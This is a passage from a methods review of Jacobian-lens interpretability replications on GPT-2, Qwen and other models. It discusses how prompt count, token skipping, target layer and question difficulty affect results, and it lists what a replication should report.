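The number of fitting prompts probably matters less. GPT-2's result barely changed between 30 and 150 sequences, and Qwen3 and GPT-2 lenses built from 65 texts gave almost the same results as those built from 100. Early layers are an exception. In GPT-2 medium, the estimation error shrank with the square root of the number of prompts, as sampling error should, but it was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20. Layer 4 would therefore need about 16 times as many prompts to match layer 20's precision. Attempts that used very little text, like the 9-billion-parameter experiment in *JLence*, are hard to interpret for the same reason.

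In GPT-2, skipping tokens had a far larger effect than adding text, but it never changed which method did best. The main GPT-2 run may not have skipped any tokens, because the first five ranks in its 150-sequence fit average 8,268, close to the 8,320 reported for early layers without skipping. Nobody has reported the same comparison for a modern model, so it isn't clear whether skipping 4 tokens instead of 16 matters for Qwen.

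The choice of target layer can determine whether a lens shows anything meaningful. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports an extreme case from Ouro, a model that runs the same layers four times. With the final state as the target, the readouts were punctuation throughout the first three loops. A lens with a nearer target could read the content in those loops, but the content's average effect was lost from one loop to the next. Ordinary transformers have no loops, and moving the target by one layer helped only slightly in Claude. Still, punctuation in a deep model's early layers could mean that the target is too far away.

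Questions that are too hard or too easy can spoil a test. In the small-model study, GPT-2 124M and Qwen3-0.6B got more than nine in ten questions wrong, which left only seven or eight cases to examine for each model. On easy questions, the concept and the answer may be so closely linked that a swap can't separate them, as in the Qwen multihop test.

None of these attempts changed one setting at a time across several models, so their results don't show how much each choice contributed. Qwen3.6-27B would be a good place to start such a comparison because two lenses already exist for it. The one in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* was fit on 25 Pile prompts, and the one in solarkyle's *jspace lenses* was fit on 100 Wikipedia prompts. Running both on the same questions would show how much the results depend on the fit alone, and wouldn't require computing a new matrix.

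### The minimum to report

A replication is hard to use if readers can't tell which of these choices produced the result. It should report at least the following:

1. **The fit.** Give the exact model version, the source, number and length of the prompts, the skipped positions and the target layer, and release the matrix. Fitting a second lens on different prompts shows how stable the readouts are.
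2. **The code checks.** With the identity matrix, the J-lens should reproduce the logit lens exactly. The slopes should also match small changes to the real network. Rounding can spoil this second check, which is why the GPT-2 author used 64-bit numbers.
3. **The questions.** Report how many the model answers correctly, and analyze those separately. State which words count as a match. Qwen can begin "Strawberry" with the token "S", so a script that checks only the first token would mark a correct answer wrong.
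4. **Both scores for both lenses.** Show next-token prediction and hidden-concept recovery at every layer, using the same states for the J-lens and the logit lens, and say how and when the layer band was chosen.
5. **The words themselves.** Print a random sample of readouts, count the distinct top tokens and repeat the search with shuffled concepts.
6. **Controls for swaps.** Swap the answer as well as the concept, and try a random direction of the same size. Copying the whole state from another prompt shows how well any edit at that position could work.
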